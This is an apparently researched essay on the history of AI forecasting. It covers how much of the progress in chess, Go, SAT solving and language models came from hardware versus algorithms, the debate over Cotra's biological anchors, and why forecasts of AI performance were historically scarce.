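If computers double in speed every 18 to 24 months, faster hardware would add between 39 and 52 rating points a year. Chess programs gained 40 to 50 points a year in total, so hardware would seem to explain all of their improvement. David Levy and Monty Newborn came close to arguing this in a 1991 book, after finding that each extra level of search the best programs gained between 1978 and 1989 went with about 200 more points. Grace finds this implausible because it leaves no room for better software. Belle's gains had also begun to shrink above a rating of 2000, and the best programs of the 1980s were rated higher than that.

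Deep Blue shows how much the gain from each doubling in speed had shrunk. It examined about 200 times as many positions per second as Deep Thought, which is 7.6 doublings. At Belle's rate, that would have added about 590 points to Deep Thought's 2600. Deep Blue's result against Kasparov in 1997 corresponds to a rating of about 2880, so the gain was 280 points, or 37 per doubling. If Deep Blue's rating is converted to the US scale, which ran about 80 points higher, the gain was nearer 47 per doubling. Six games are too few to establish the exact number, and both figures include gains that came from IBM's improvements to the program rather than from hardware. Even so, a doubling at this level added perhaps half as many points as it had for Belle.

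Go programs showed the same pattern. In a 2008 experiment that Grace reports, programmers repeatedly doubled the number of practice games that a strong program, MoGo, and a weak one, FatMan, could play before choosing a move. Each doubling added roughly 100 rating points in the middle of the range and fewer further up. A 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of games. For the two programs to start out equal, FatMan needed 1,024 practice games per move and MoGo only 64, so MoGo's better method was worth about four doublings.

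### Grace's division of progress

Grace wanted to know how much of the progress in six areas of computing came from algorithms. In some areas she could compare programs on the same computer. The Boolean satisfiability contest, for instance, used identical processors in 2007 and 2009. In chess and Go she took the overall gain and subtracted what faster hardware had probably contributed. For physics she relied on a chart in a report by other scientists.

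| Field | Progress | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability | 5–15% faster per year | Little or none, since contests used similar processors |
| Chess | About 50 points a year | About half |
| Go | About one stone a year | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year | Unclear |
| Physics simulations | Varied | About half |
| Mixed integer programming, a kind of planning problem | Speed doubled every year | None, since all versions ran on modern hardware |
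| Machine learning | Shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | No estimate |

Katja Grace's 2013 study "Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" concluded that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much to progress as better hardware. Hardware therefore accounted for between half and two thirds of the total. If these six fields were typical, a forecast based only on hardware would have underestimated the rate of progress by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

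The problems used to measure progress may not have been typical. One researcher, for example, compiled a list of satisfiability problems to show how fast solvers were improving, and the time for one of them fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996, a 16,000-fold improvement. On the problems that solver contests reused between 2007 and 2011, solving times fell by an average of 19 percent a year. The records are also noisy, and a later table by the same researcher gives the 1994 time as 311 seconds instead of 1,805.

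Chess ratings can mix the effects of better hardware and better software. Around the end of 2008, the Swedish rating list moved some programs to a much faster computer, just as a strong new program, Rybka 3, took the lead. The top rating jumped, and the list alone can't show which change was responsible. Grace separated the two effects by noting that the average program on the list had gained 120 points, which must have come from the faster computer, and that two other lists showed a jump for Rybka without new hardware. Software clearly mattered in this period, because the best program of 2013 was 256 points stronger than the best of 2006 on equal processors.

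The US president's science advisers made a stronger claim for algorithms in 2010, writing that gains from algorithms had in many areas "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Their evidence came from linear solvers, programs for one kind of optimisation, as Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson point out in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*. The computer scientist Edward Lazowska defended the broader claim but admitted that software progress is harder to measure on tasks that aren't numerical, according to the Computing Community Consortium's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011). He cited recent progress in speech recognition, language understanding and computer vision, but gave no rate. AI forecasters needed figures for those fields, and Grace hadn't separated the contributions of hardware and algorithms there either. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeated her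 overall estimate but added "with low confidence".

### Compute and results in five applications

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of how much computing power programs had used and how well they had performed in chess, Go and three economically valuable applications.

| Application | Gain from ten times more compute | Variation that compute explains | Data points |
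|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature forecasts three days ahead | One third of a degree Fahrenheit less error | 94% | 22 |
| Predicting the shape of proteins | 6.7 points on a scale of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| BP's search for oil at sea | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

In each case, compute had to grow by a constant factor for results to improve by a fixed amount. When compute doubles at a steady rate, results therefore improve in a straight line, which helps forecasters. For example, the error of three-day weather forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, while the computing power of the US weather agency grew by about half every year. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes between five and six years. Cutting the error from 3 degrees to 2 would take three tenfold increases, or about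 17 years.

The other rows need more caution. The protein figure rests on five programs, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers the team read reported computing power. Of four oil companies, the team kept only BP, because it had too little data for two and distrusted the data for the third. BP's figure is also corrected for the fact that new oil gets harder to find.

A bigger difficulty is interpreting the share of progress that compute "explains". Computers and methods both improved year after year, so a statistical fit that includes only computers will attribute some of the methods' effect to computers. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the share as including the algorithm changes needed to use the extra power. They defend the causal claim mainly with experiments from within the fields, such as weather forecasters' tests of whether a longer calculation gives a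 better forecast. These experiments show that compute helps, but not that it accounts for 88 percent of the improvement in chess.

In chess, a gain of 242 points per tenfold increase is 73 per doubling, almost the same as Belle's 77. But Belle was a single program playing below 2000, and Thompson and colleagues fitted a line through many programs with ratings up to about 3500. If extra speed helped each program less and less, the line could stay straight only because programmers kept replacing programs with ones that used the speed better. Grace's figure of half and the later study's 88 percent therefore conflict less than they seem to, because Grace tried to exclude the effect of new methods and the later study included it.

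For Go, the two approaches happen to agree. After 1990, the computing used by Go programs grew 95 percent a year, nearly doubling annually. If each doubling added 100 rating points and an amateur rank equals 230 points, as on AlphaGo's scale, hardware would account for about 0.4 of the one stone that programs gained each year.

### Old programs on new computers

Testing a modern program on weak hardware, or an old one on strong hardware, separates the effects of hardware and software more cleanly. Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, repeatedly halved the thinking time of Stockfish 8, a leading chess program from 2016, and measured how many rating points it lost each time.

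| Positions examined per move | Rating | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,300 | 1903 to 2802 | 225 points |
| 68,300 to 1.1 million | 2802 to 3205 | 101 points |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3205 to 3302 | 24 points |

Within one program, the rating gain from a doubling fell by about nine tenths. Extrapolating from the gain in the lowest range would have predicted a rating of over 4,600 at the top. The gain also varies between programs. In a similar test with Houdini 3, a doubling at four million positions per move still added about 70 points, compared with less than 30 for Stockfish 8.

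Hippke then found that home computers were fast enough by 1997 to run Stockfish 8 at Kasparov's level. (An earlier version of the test gave 1994, a figure that Thompson and colleagues repeat, but there Hippke had inferred speeds from general chip ratings instead of chess benchmarks.) Programs actually written for home computers reached Kasparov's level in about 2006, about nine years after the hardware was fast enough. Writers on AI call such a gap a *hardware overhang*. Because of such gaps, even a forecaster who knew exactly how much computing a task requires would learn only the earliest date at which AI could do it.

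The opposite test, running old software on new hardware, is harder. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke matched Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, against a current Stockfish on a modern machine. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which shows that it is better but not by how much. Hippke then compared two versions of Stockfish, released in 2013 and 2021. The old version needed about 32 times as much computing to play as well as the new one, so software contributed about five doublings. Over the same eight years, the speed of a good processor for under $1,000 rose eightfold, so hardware contributed three.

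Hardware's share of the gain is less clear in rating points, because it depends on how the gap between the versions is measured. Eight times more computing gave the old version 189 points. That is half of the 379-point gap on a rating list that includes many other programs, or 30 percent of the 631-point gap in the Stockfish team's own matches between versions, which exaggerate differences. Hippke tested only fast games of 30 seconds or less.

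### Why the split depends on the target

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had prompted these tests by offering prizes. His *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) argues that progress has three sources: programmers write better software, engineers build faster computers, and programmers also adapt their software to the faster computers. This adaptation makes it impossible to give one number for software progress.

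He proposed two matches to show this. In the first, the old program runs on its original hardware, and the experimenter finds how little computing power the new program needs to beat it. In the second, the new program runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter finds how much computing power the old program needs to catch up. The new program might win the first match with 1 percent of the old hardware, a hundredfold improvement, while the old program might need 10,000 times the new hardware to win the second, and both figures would be correct.

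According to Hippke's results, modern software could probably have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, while modern hardware offers well over a thousand times as much as the winner had. Hardware therefore contributed more to reaching a 1995 level of play, but software contributed more to reaching a 2015 level, because the old programs gained so little from extra speed that almost no amount of it would have been enough.

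Grace found a similar pattern in satisfiability, where solvers improved more on harder problems. By one of her two measures, solvers after two years took 57 percent longer on randomly generated problems that had taken less than a second, but only 12 percent as long on those that had taken over 100 seconds. Her other measure, based on the slower problems of each type, showed no such trend. Programmers evidently worked on the problems that current machines could almost solve and let performance on the easy ones slip.

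A better method may also be useless until computers are fast enough. A chess program that judges each position more carefully examines fewer of them, which does more harm than good when it can only look a few moves ahead. Neural networks need a great deal of computing for training before they can play at all. One commenter on Christiano's post gave the example of KataGo, a Go program that reaches a strong amateur rank on a single processor core while playing out just one line per move. Older programs can't reach that rank even on large clusters. Nobody could have trained KataGo's network on the machines of 1997, yet its advantage is usually counted entirely as software progress because it wins on the same machine.

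A forecaster can't simply add a hardware trend to a software trend, because some software progress depends on faster computers. If chips had stopped improving in 1997, programmers would have found fewer of the methods that made later chess programs stronger than Deep Blue.

### Allen and Greaves against Kurzweil

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn’t Near*, an objection to Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity. They accepted that hardware might keep improving, but thought that software with human-level intelligence would require a deep scientific understanding of how people think, and that such understanding doesn't grow exponentially.

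Allen and Greaves argued that understanding of the brain doesn't improve exponentially. Discoveries come irregularly, and occasionally one forces scientists to revise what they thought they knew. The subject also gets harder as scientists go deeper, because each level of detail requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake". They argued that a brain scan wouldn't remove the difficulty, just as a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy doesn't explain how the bird flies. They also doubted that researchers would build an equivalent of the brain from scratch, since AI didn't seem to be improving exponentially either.

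In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen had cited only an essay from 2001 and seemed not to have read the book whose title he was mocking. Kurzweil repeated his argument from the small size of the human genome and cited the science advisers' 2010 report as evidence that software was improving quickly. The report's main example was a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this 43-million-fold speedup, and better algorithms contributed a factor of 43,000. Grace thinks the example was very likely chosen because its speedup was so large, and it has little to do with understanding brains or language.

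AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) observes that we can't tell whether a goal is out of reach by a particular year if we know only that progress is slow and the goal is far away. Allen had no rate of progress, and the same criticism applies to Kurzweil, who had many rates for hardware but none for the step from hardware to intelligence.

The complexity brake still describes neuroscience rather well, since the field has no general account of how people think. But it mattered less than Allen and Greaves expected. Researchers built systems that converse, write programs and prove theorems by training large networks on text, without first working out how people do these things.

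### Cotra's model and the dispute over brain-based dates

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made the most thorough attempt to supply the missing step. In 2020 she estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Moravec had compared the brain with the computer that runs a program. Cotra also asked how much computing it would take to train the program.

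She started from a brain that performs about 10^15 operations per second. A person who learns for thirty years, or about a billion seconds, then uses

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations

That was the smallest of her estimates for training. The largest, about 10^41, was the computing done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. Other estimates, based on how much data neural networks need and on the size of the genome, fell between the two. She weighted each estimate, then projected the price of computing, how much developers would spend, and how quickly better methods would reduce the computing required. Earlier brain-based forecasts had not explicitly projected this last factor, algorithmic progress. According to *Biological Anchors*, a post on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, her 169-page report gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent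 by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, attacked the approach in the 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains, evolution and engineers use computation in such different ways that the amount one needs is almost useless for predicting the amount another will need. A forecaster has to know the method to predict how much intelligence a given amount of computing will produce, and Yudkowsky expected the decisive method to be one nobody had found yet. He grouped Cotra's calculation with Moravec's. He also expected AI to arrive sooner than she did, though he gave few numbers of his own.

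Holden Karnofsky, one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the essay attacked assumptions the report explicitly didn't make. Cotra had not claimed that developers would build AI by imitating evolution, or that her computing estimates alone settled the date. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the method as a way to set limits. If existing methods would be enough with a certain very large amount of computing, the year in which that amount becomes affordable is an upper limit on the date, because a better method could only bring the date forward.

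This is a reasonable use of the numbers, and Yudkowsky's point about unknown methods doesn't count against the late limit. But this approach gives no early limit, and most people who quoted the report quoted its median. The late limit also assumes that existing methods would work at some affordable scale, which was the point in dispute.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) concludes that Cotra was right that larger training runs would drive progress, and that events mostly supported her assumptions over her critics'. But it no longer considers a date in the 2050s plausible, and says most current forecasts run from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

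One reason was probably Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years. In 2024 Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, mostly at the research institute Epoch AI, estimated from language models released between 2012 and 2023 that it had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. Over five years, halving every 30 months reduces the computing needed by a factor of 4, while halving every eight months reduces it by a factor of about 180. The difference is 5.5 doublings, equivalent to 14 years of cheaper hardware if the price of computing halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed. After five years, the error in the software rate had therefore moved the forecast date by more than a decade.

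### Algorithmic progress in language models

The eight-month figure has the same weakness as a single figure for chess. Hans Gundlach, Neil Thompson and colleagues tested it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, then trained small models with individual improvements removed to measure how much each contributed. The improvements they tested accounted for a factor of less than 10, and others in the literature for less than another 10, which gives a combined factor of less than 100, far below 22,000.

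Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer. Before 2017, language models were usually LSTMs, which process a text one word after another. The transformer relates all the words in a passage to each other at once. Its advantage was modest for small models but grew with the amount of compute. After extrapolating to the largest models, the team could account for a factor of about 6,900, most of it from this one change. Somebody who trained only small models would have seen far slower progress over the same years. Part of the "algorithmic" progress in language models would therefore have been worth little without the growth in computing, which is the same point Christiano made about chess.

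Training compute predicts a good deal about a model's performance. Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) examined 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025. Among the most capable models, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance. Among the others, technique mattered much more, and two models from the same company could differ more than fortyfold in how efficiently they used compute. Forecasters can therefore predict how well the best model of a given year will perform more reliably than how much compute it will take to match that model a year later.

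Prediction from training compute fails more often when developers change how they train. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. By OpenAI's figures, it solved 37 percent of the problems on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. The much smaller o3-mini solved 87 percent, because OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. Ranking the two by initial training compute would have given the wrong order. Mathematics was also the area where newer models exceeded the limits that Zhang, Jin and colleagues had estimated from compute.

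These results support part of what the hardware forecasters believed. Moravec and Legg expected abilities to follow once researchers had much more computing and programs that learned, and that is roughly what happened. Moravec was also right that AI's disappointments before 1990 were weak evidence of what faster machines would do. Critics who expected software to make no progress however fast computers became were wrong.

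Estimates of the brain's computing power are worse predictors of what AI can do. DeepSeek-V3, a language model from December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, which takes about 7.4 × 10^10 operations. At 50 tokens per second it needs 3.7 × 10^12 operations per second, about 4 percent of Moravec's figure for the brain. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly 35 times what a brain would perform in thirty years by Moravec's estimate. The model writes faster than any person and can supply far more facts, but it is worse at some things that children do easily. A forecaster in 1998 could not have used either the running or the training figure to predict which tasks it could do.

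## Why were forecasts of AI performance so scarce?

By 2010, researchers had been scoring programs in chess, Go and speech recognition for decades, and some of them knew how performance grew with data or computing power. But they rarely used this knowledge to predict how well a program would do by a given year. There are several plausible, overlapping reasons, and none explains the scarcity of forecasts in every field.

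### No common scale

At the end of his 1994 article on computer chess in Dr. Dobb's, Coles named speech and language, robotics, and common-sense reasoning as AI's next big problems. Chess had a ready-made linear scale, he wrote, so researchers could always see how far they were from their goal. The other problems had no such scale, and "how to define such a metric becomes part of the problem". A program might answer 80 percent of one list of common-sense questions and 5 percent of another, and nobody could tell from those scores how close it was to human performance.

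Forecasts from outside AI show how much an established measure helps. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, lists old predictions that are precise enough to check. A 1972 forecast put atmospheric carbon dioxide in 2000 at 380 parts per million, and a 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. The actual figures were about 370 and 6.1 billion. Scientists had measured carbon dioxide continuously since 1958 and governments count their citizens, so forecasters could extend past data and others could check the results. A 1964 prediction, apparently from RAND's study, was that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, or one that beat people at chess.

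This explanation works well for common sense but badly for speech. Coles counted speech among the fields without a scale, although NIST had been comparing word error rates for years. He was partly right, because a 10 percent error rate on telephone calls is a very different achievement from 10 percent on newspaper text read aloud. But a forecaster could still have chosen one kind of recording and predicted its error rate.

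Researchers could also have built better scales. Elo's method needs only the results of contests between pairs, and a judge choosing the better of two translations provides such a result. From 2007 a yearly translation workshop, WMT, had people rank the output of competing systems, but only against other systems from the same year. If the organisers had entered a few old systems every year, they could have put old and new systems on one scale.

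### Tests that kept changing

Once most entrants do well on a test, it no longer shows which method is best, so researchers move to a harder one. In 2004 DARPA invited teams to race driverless vehicles across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert, and the best vehicle travelled a little over seven. In 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course of 132 miles, and DARPA then moved the contest to streets with traffic. The desert race produced only two results, about 5 percent of the distance and then 100 percent, which aren't enough to show a trend. Speech researchers also kept moving to harder recordings.

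A changed test doesn't have to end the record, though. In NIST's tests on meetings, the best error rate with table microphones rose from 38.1 percent in 2005 to 46.3 percent in 2006. Suppose somebody had run the 2005 system on the 2006 recordings and it had got 50 percent of the words wrong. (This figure is invented.) The new system would then have made 46.3/50, or 0.926, times as many errors as the old one on the same speech. Applied to the earlier recordings, the same ratio gives

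38.1 × 0.926 = 35.3 percent

The systems would have improved by about 7 percent while the recordings got harder. Statistical offices use the same method when they replace an old product in a price index. The method assumes that a system's advantage on one set of recordings carries over to another, which is only roughly true, but it would have given forecasters a usable series.

Changing tests made forecasting harder, but researchers had a fairly easy remedy and little reason to use it. Changing tests are also a weaker explanation for vision, where the PASCAL contest kept its list of objects fixed and still seems to have led to no forecasts.

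### Caution after failed predictions

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a banquet address to the Operations Research Society of America, published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Simon said that machines that think, learn and create already existed. He expected the range of problems they could handle to match that of the human mind "in a visible future" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). He also made four predictions for the next ten years. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, looked for the closest match to each prediction.

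| Prediction for 1967 | Sullivan's assessment in 1997 |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Arguably fulfilled in 1997 by Deep Blue |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Closest match in 1996, when a program solved the Robbins problem, a question in algebra from the 1930s |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No match came to mind |
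| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or statements about them | Hard to assess, though computer models had become influential |

Only the chess prediction had a clear test. Whether the others came true depends on what counts as "important" or "considerable", and people have scored them differently. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) still counted only the chess prediction as fulfilled, although Sullivan had found at least a partial match for the theorem prediction. AI programs have since proved much more important theorems.

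The criticism began long before 1967 and, according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, came from mathematicians as well as psychologists. In *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (Bellman, 1958), the RAND mathematician Richard Bellman offered a sarcastic "Principle of Optimism" to anyone who wanted to be honoured as a prophet in their own time: "Never make negative predictions." Simon and Newell (1958) summed up his view of their forecasts as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" in *Letter to the Editor—Reply*.

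Coles later asked Simon about the chess prediction. Simon seemed embarrassed but argued that it was still valid, because he had assumed that more people would work on the problem during the ten years. The wording that Sullivan quotes does not include this condition, and it refers to the speed at which research was already progressing.

Other famous failed forecasts were partly invented. People often quote Simon's 1960 statement that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as rough manual work and dealing with others face to face, so he may not have meant human-level AI. In the 1970 *Life* article that included the promise Minsky denied making, Darrach also reported that other researchers said they would need fifteen years to build a machine of average human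 intelligence. Bertram Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, later said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

Even AI researchers could get these stories wrong. In *AI: Great Expectations* (1988), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote that a Stanford professor had predicted in 1962 that programming would be obsolete by 1963 because people would talk to neural networks in English. The professor was Bernard Widrow, whose paper had said that people would teach the machine in "the language of men" instead of programming it. In a 2025 commentary on the column, Brooks admitted that he had overstated the claim. A researcher deciding whether to publish a date therefore had to consider how others might retell it, as well as whether it was right.

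Experts mostly stopped discussing dates for human-level AI after about 1973, but the field was not in decline the whole time. Nils Nilsson, a historian whom Muehlhauser cites, calls 1975 to 1985 AI's "boomtimes", when the excitement was about expert systems.

Researchers worried about that boom too. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel discussion at a 1984 AI conference. Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which, five years later, the big government projects had failed, every start-up had collapsed and researchers were renaming their projects to hide the connection with AI. He thought this scenario unlikely. People often credit the panel with coining the term "AI winter", but McDermott said that "some" already used it.

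Roger Schank, also of Yale, said a colleague had once warned him that he was promising too much, and he had replied that he could do it in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he said, and now he wasn't sure fifty would be enough. He was most worried about large companies that had set up AI groups with barely trained staff, and he advised his listeners to ask each of them, "When do you expect what?" No panellist answered that question for the field with a score and a date. A man from a large company said his group was already trying to drop the term "AI" as part of its "expectation management".

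Others on the panel were less worried. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had built a successful expert system, doubted that disappointed customers would stop supporting research, since they would still have some useful programs. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shake-out among companies but thought government funding would probably rise. In 1988 Brooks wrote that expert systems had recently entered their bust, so the fear of a collapse was reasonable. Researchers could then lose support immediately for a pessimistic forecast or later for an optimistic one. The speech researchers who kept their 1997 survey answers private gave much the same reason for doing so.

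However, few researchers made forecasts even before the failures. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications don't mention how fast their authors expected progress towards human-level AI. Simon and Minsky were unusual in 1960, and their later embarrassment can't explain why others were already silent. Caution also explains the lack of long-range forecasts better than the lack of modest ones. Predicting a 15 percent error rate on next year's news broadcasts and getting 17 percent would not have ended anyone's career.

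### Ideas that nobody could schedule

In 1977 John McCarthy gave an estimate of "five to 500 years" and said the breakthroughs he thought AI needed would take "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. In 1981 Minsky was quoting a similar range, four to 400 years. Such wide ranges predated the failures of the 1960s. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study's estimate that machines would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He allowed five years to develop a partnership between people and computers and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen might be ten or 500.

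Even a range this wide can be turned into probabilities. Suppose that every doubling of the waiting time between 5 and 500 years is equally likely. The chance that the breakthroughs arrive within *t* years is then

ln(*t*/5) / ln(100)

which gives 30 percent by 1997 and 50 percent by 2027. McCarthy gave no probabilities himself.

McCarthy had a sensible reason for being so vague, because general AI seemed to him to depend on a breakthrough rather than on many small improvements. Suppose a goal requires a single breakthrough that takes 20 years on average and has the same chance of arriving each year until it does. The 80 percent range for its arrival then runs from about 2 to 46 years from now. If the goal instead requires 25 small improvements in sequence, each taking 0.8 years on average, the expected wait is still 20 years, but the delays and lucky breaks mostly cancel out and the range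 shrinks to between about 15 and 25 years. Chess was more like this second case, which is one reason a straight line worked so well.

Brooks thought intelligence was a "vast, complex collection of simpler processes" rather than something with a single key. Even on that view, which should have made forecasting easier, nobody knew how many processes there were or how long each would take to work out.

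The few people who published forecasts with dates provide some evidence for this explanation. Moravec and Waltz thought that AI was limited by hardware, so they could extrapolate from hardware trends. Researchers who thought that AI was limited by a lack of ideas had no comparable trend to extrapolate.

But the chip industry made forecasts despite uncertainty about ideas. Its roadmap coloured parts of its tables red where no manufacturing solution was known, and still gave each of those parts a number and a year. AI researchers could have done something similar for translation or vision. And over one or two years, researchers could expect existing methods to produce most of the gains, so the need for breakthroughs is a poor reason for not predicting the results of the next contest.

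### Who needed the forecasts?

Chip companies put up with the uncertainty because they needed a common schedule. A manufacturer needs new exposure machines, chemicals and test equipment at about the same time to make a new generation of chips, and it buys most of them from companies that take years to develop them. A supplier loses sales if it finishes two years late and ties up money needlessly if it finishes two years early. American firms began a joint roadmap in 1992, and it became international at the end of the decade. Participants agreed on what to measure, and companies treated the numbers as targets for investment, as they had with Moore's law.

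AI laboratories didn't depend on one another in this way. A laboratory in Edinburgh building a translation program could keep the same schedule whether one in Pittsburgh reached 10 percent errors in 2006 or 2009. To publish, researchers mainly had to beat last year's score. Funders had more reason to care about later years, and DARPA did set yearly target error rates for speech when it had to decide whether to continue a programme. But in 1984 Schank reported that a DARPA official had complained to him of having more research money than researchers. A funder with that problem has little use for a forecast of which project will reach which score.

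There was some demand for forecasts. In 1995 the Alberta Research Council, a Canadian public research body, became interested in an online betting game that some of its staff had built. One department head called it "a cheap way to get the opinions of 600 people", according to Ars Electronica's *Idea Futures*. The council planned to track new technology with the game and give it some staff time, a tiny effort compared with the chip roadmap.

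This explanation fits the commercial boom of the 1980s less well. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, and one expert system saved its owner, Digital Equipment Corporation, about $40 million a year. Companies with that much at stake had reason to forecast how well such systems would work in five years. They may have done so and kept the forecasts private. The chip industry published its forecasts because many separate firms had to plan around them, so public forecasts may require a group of customers who gain by sharing them.

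Forecasts can also become common without customers. Sempere's *Hurdles of Using Forecasting as a Tool for Making Sense of AI Progress* found in 2023 that most questions about AI on forecasting sites were not tied to any decision. One question was how many papers on language processing would appear online by 2030. Because the sites paid badly or not at all, most of the people answering were hobbyists, who needed a place to forecast more than they needed a client.

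### Where could a forecaster register a claim?

In 1988 Robin Hanson, who was still working in AI, had the idea of betting markets on questions in science and technology, where people would have to back their opinions with money. Gambling laws were an obstacle, so he tried a play-money game by email but never quite got it going. In 1994 a group of enthusiasts in Calgary built a version for the web. It had about 30 users within a month of its announcement in September, and more than 600 by April 1995. Players could add their own claims, and they used mailing lists to make the wording more precise before betting began.

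From the end of 1994, a speech researcher could have registered a claim that the best error rate on news broadcasts would be below 15 percent in 1998, and watched the price move as results came in. The game later became the Foresight Exchange. Pennock, Lawrence and colleagues found in *Extracting collective probabilistic forecasts from Web games* that its prices gave accurate forecasts, so play money was probably good enough.

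In 1999 the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, started a small real-money market for its senior associates. Traders bought and sold coupons that would pay 100 if a claim turned out to be true, so the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell gave a range for the probability they assigned to it. Foresight Institute's *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) describes two new claims about AI. One was that the first intelligence in a computer would be an "upload", a copy of a particular person's brain, and it stood at 52 to 55 percent. The other was that somebody would make an upload before 2030, and it stood at 20 to 60 percent. Neither claim was about a level of performance. The traders had added only $1,300 that year, and anyone who bet on the second claim might have to wait thirty years for the money.

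Long Bets, a site run by the Long Now Foundation, encouraged even longer waits. KurzweilAI presented the wager between Kapor and Kurzweil as the site's inaugural bet. Another early entry, from 2002, was a prediction that passengers would routinely fly in pilotless planes by 2030. Because bets have to run for at least two years and the winnings go to charity, the site suits public arguments about the distant future, but not forecasts of next year's error rate.

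A site made for short-term questions could produce a result much sooner. *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (Metaculus, 2015), a question about Go, opened on the forecasting site Metaculus on 22 December 2015. It was settled by mid-March, after AlphaGo's match with Lee, so the 131 forecasters could see how they had done within three months. They ended at 90 percent, but over the whole period they scored slightly worse than if they had always answered 50 percent. They had probably been doubtful until DeepMind announced the win over Fan in January.

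The accuracy of older forecasts could seldom be measured this way. In 2019 Muehlhauser looked for studies of how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been, and commissioned one himself, but found it hard to learn much from them. The most obvious problem was vague wording, but forecasters had also rarely said how confident they were. If half of someone's predictions come true, their calibration is excellent if they gave each one a 50 percent chance and terrible if they gave each one 90 percent. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), is 0.25 in the first case and 0.41 in the second, and lower is better.

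Sometimes a forecast was precise but the data to check it were missing. A 1980 forecast predicted the number of cities that would have over a million people in 2000, but neither of the sources in the commissioned study had a figure for that exact year. AI forecasts have the same problem because NIST stopped its tests of English telephone speech in 2004, three years before the last of DARPA's target dates. Muehlhauser also found that studies usually didn't compare forecasts with a simple method, such as extending the old trend, and that even the best-known forecasting projects apparently never went back to check their own predictions. Forecasters have little reason to be careful if they don't expect their predictions to be checked.

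This explains why people learned so little from old forecasts better than it explains why there were so few. Anyone can write down a score and a date. Edwards needed only a willing opponent to bet $50 on a chess rating, and the Go bet between Tromp and Cook worked the same way. The web game was open for most of the period, and players could have used it to make claims about error rates if they had wanted to.

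### Were the forecasts there but unread?

Perhaps forecasts of AI performance were less scarce than they seemed. The people who collected old predictions in the 2010s were looking for dates of human-level AI, mostly in writing by futurists and well-known AI scientists. A forecast of word error rates in a conference paper would not have interested them, even if they had found it. Moore's surveys of speech researchers, Church's tenfold decline and the three-week training forecast at Bell Laboratories all appeared in specialist literature.

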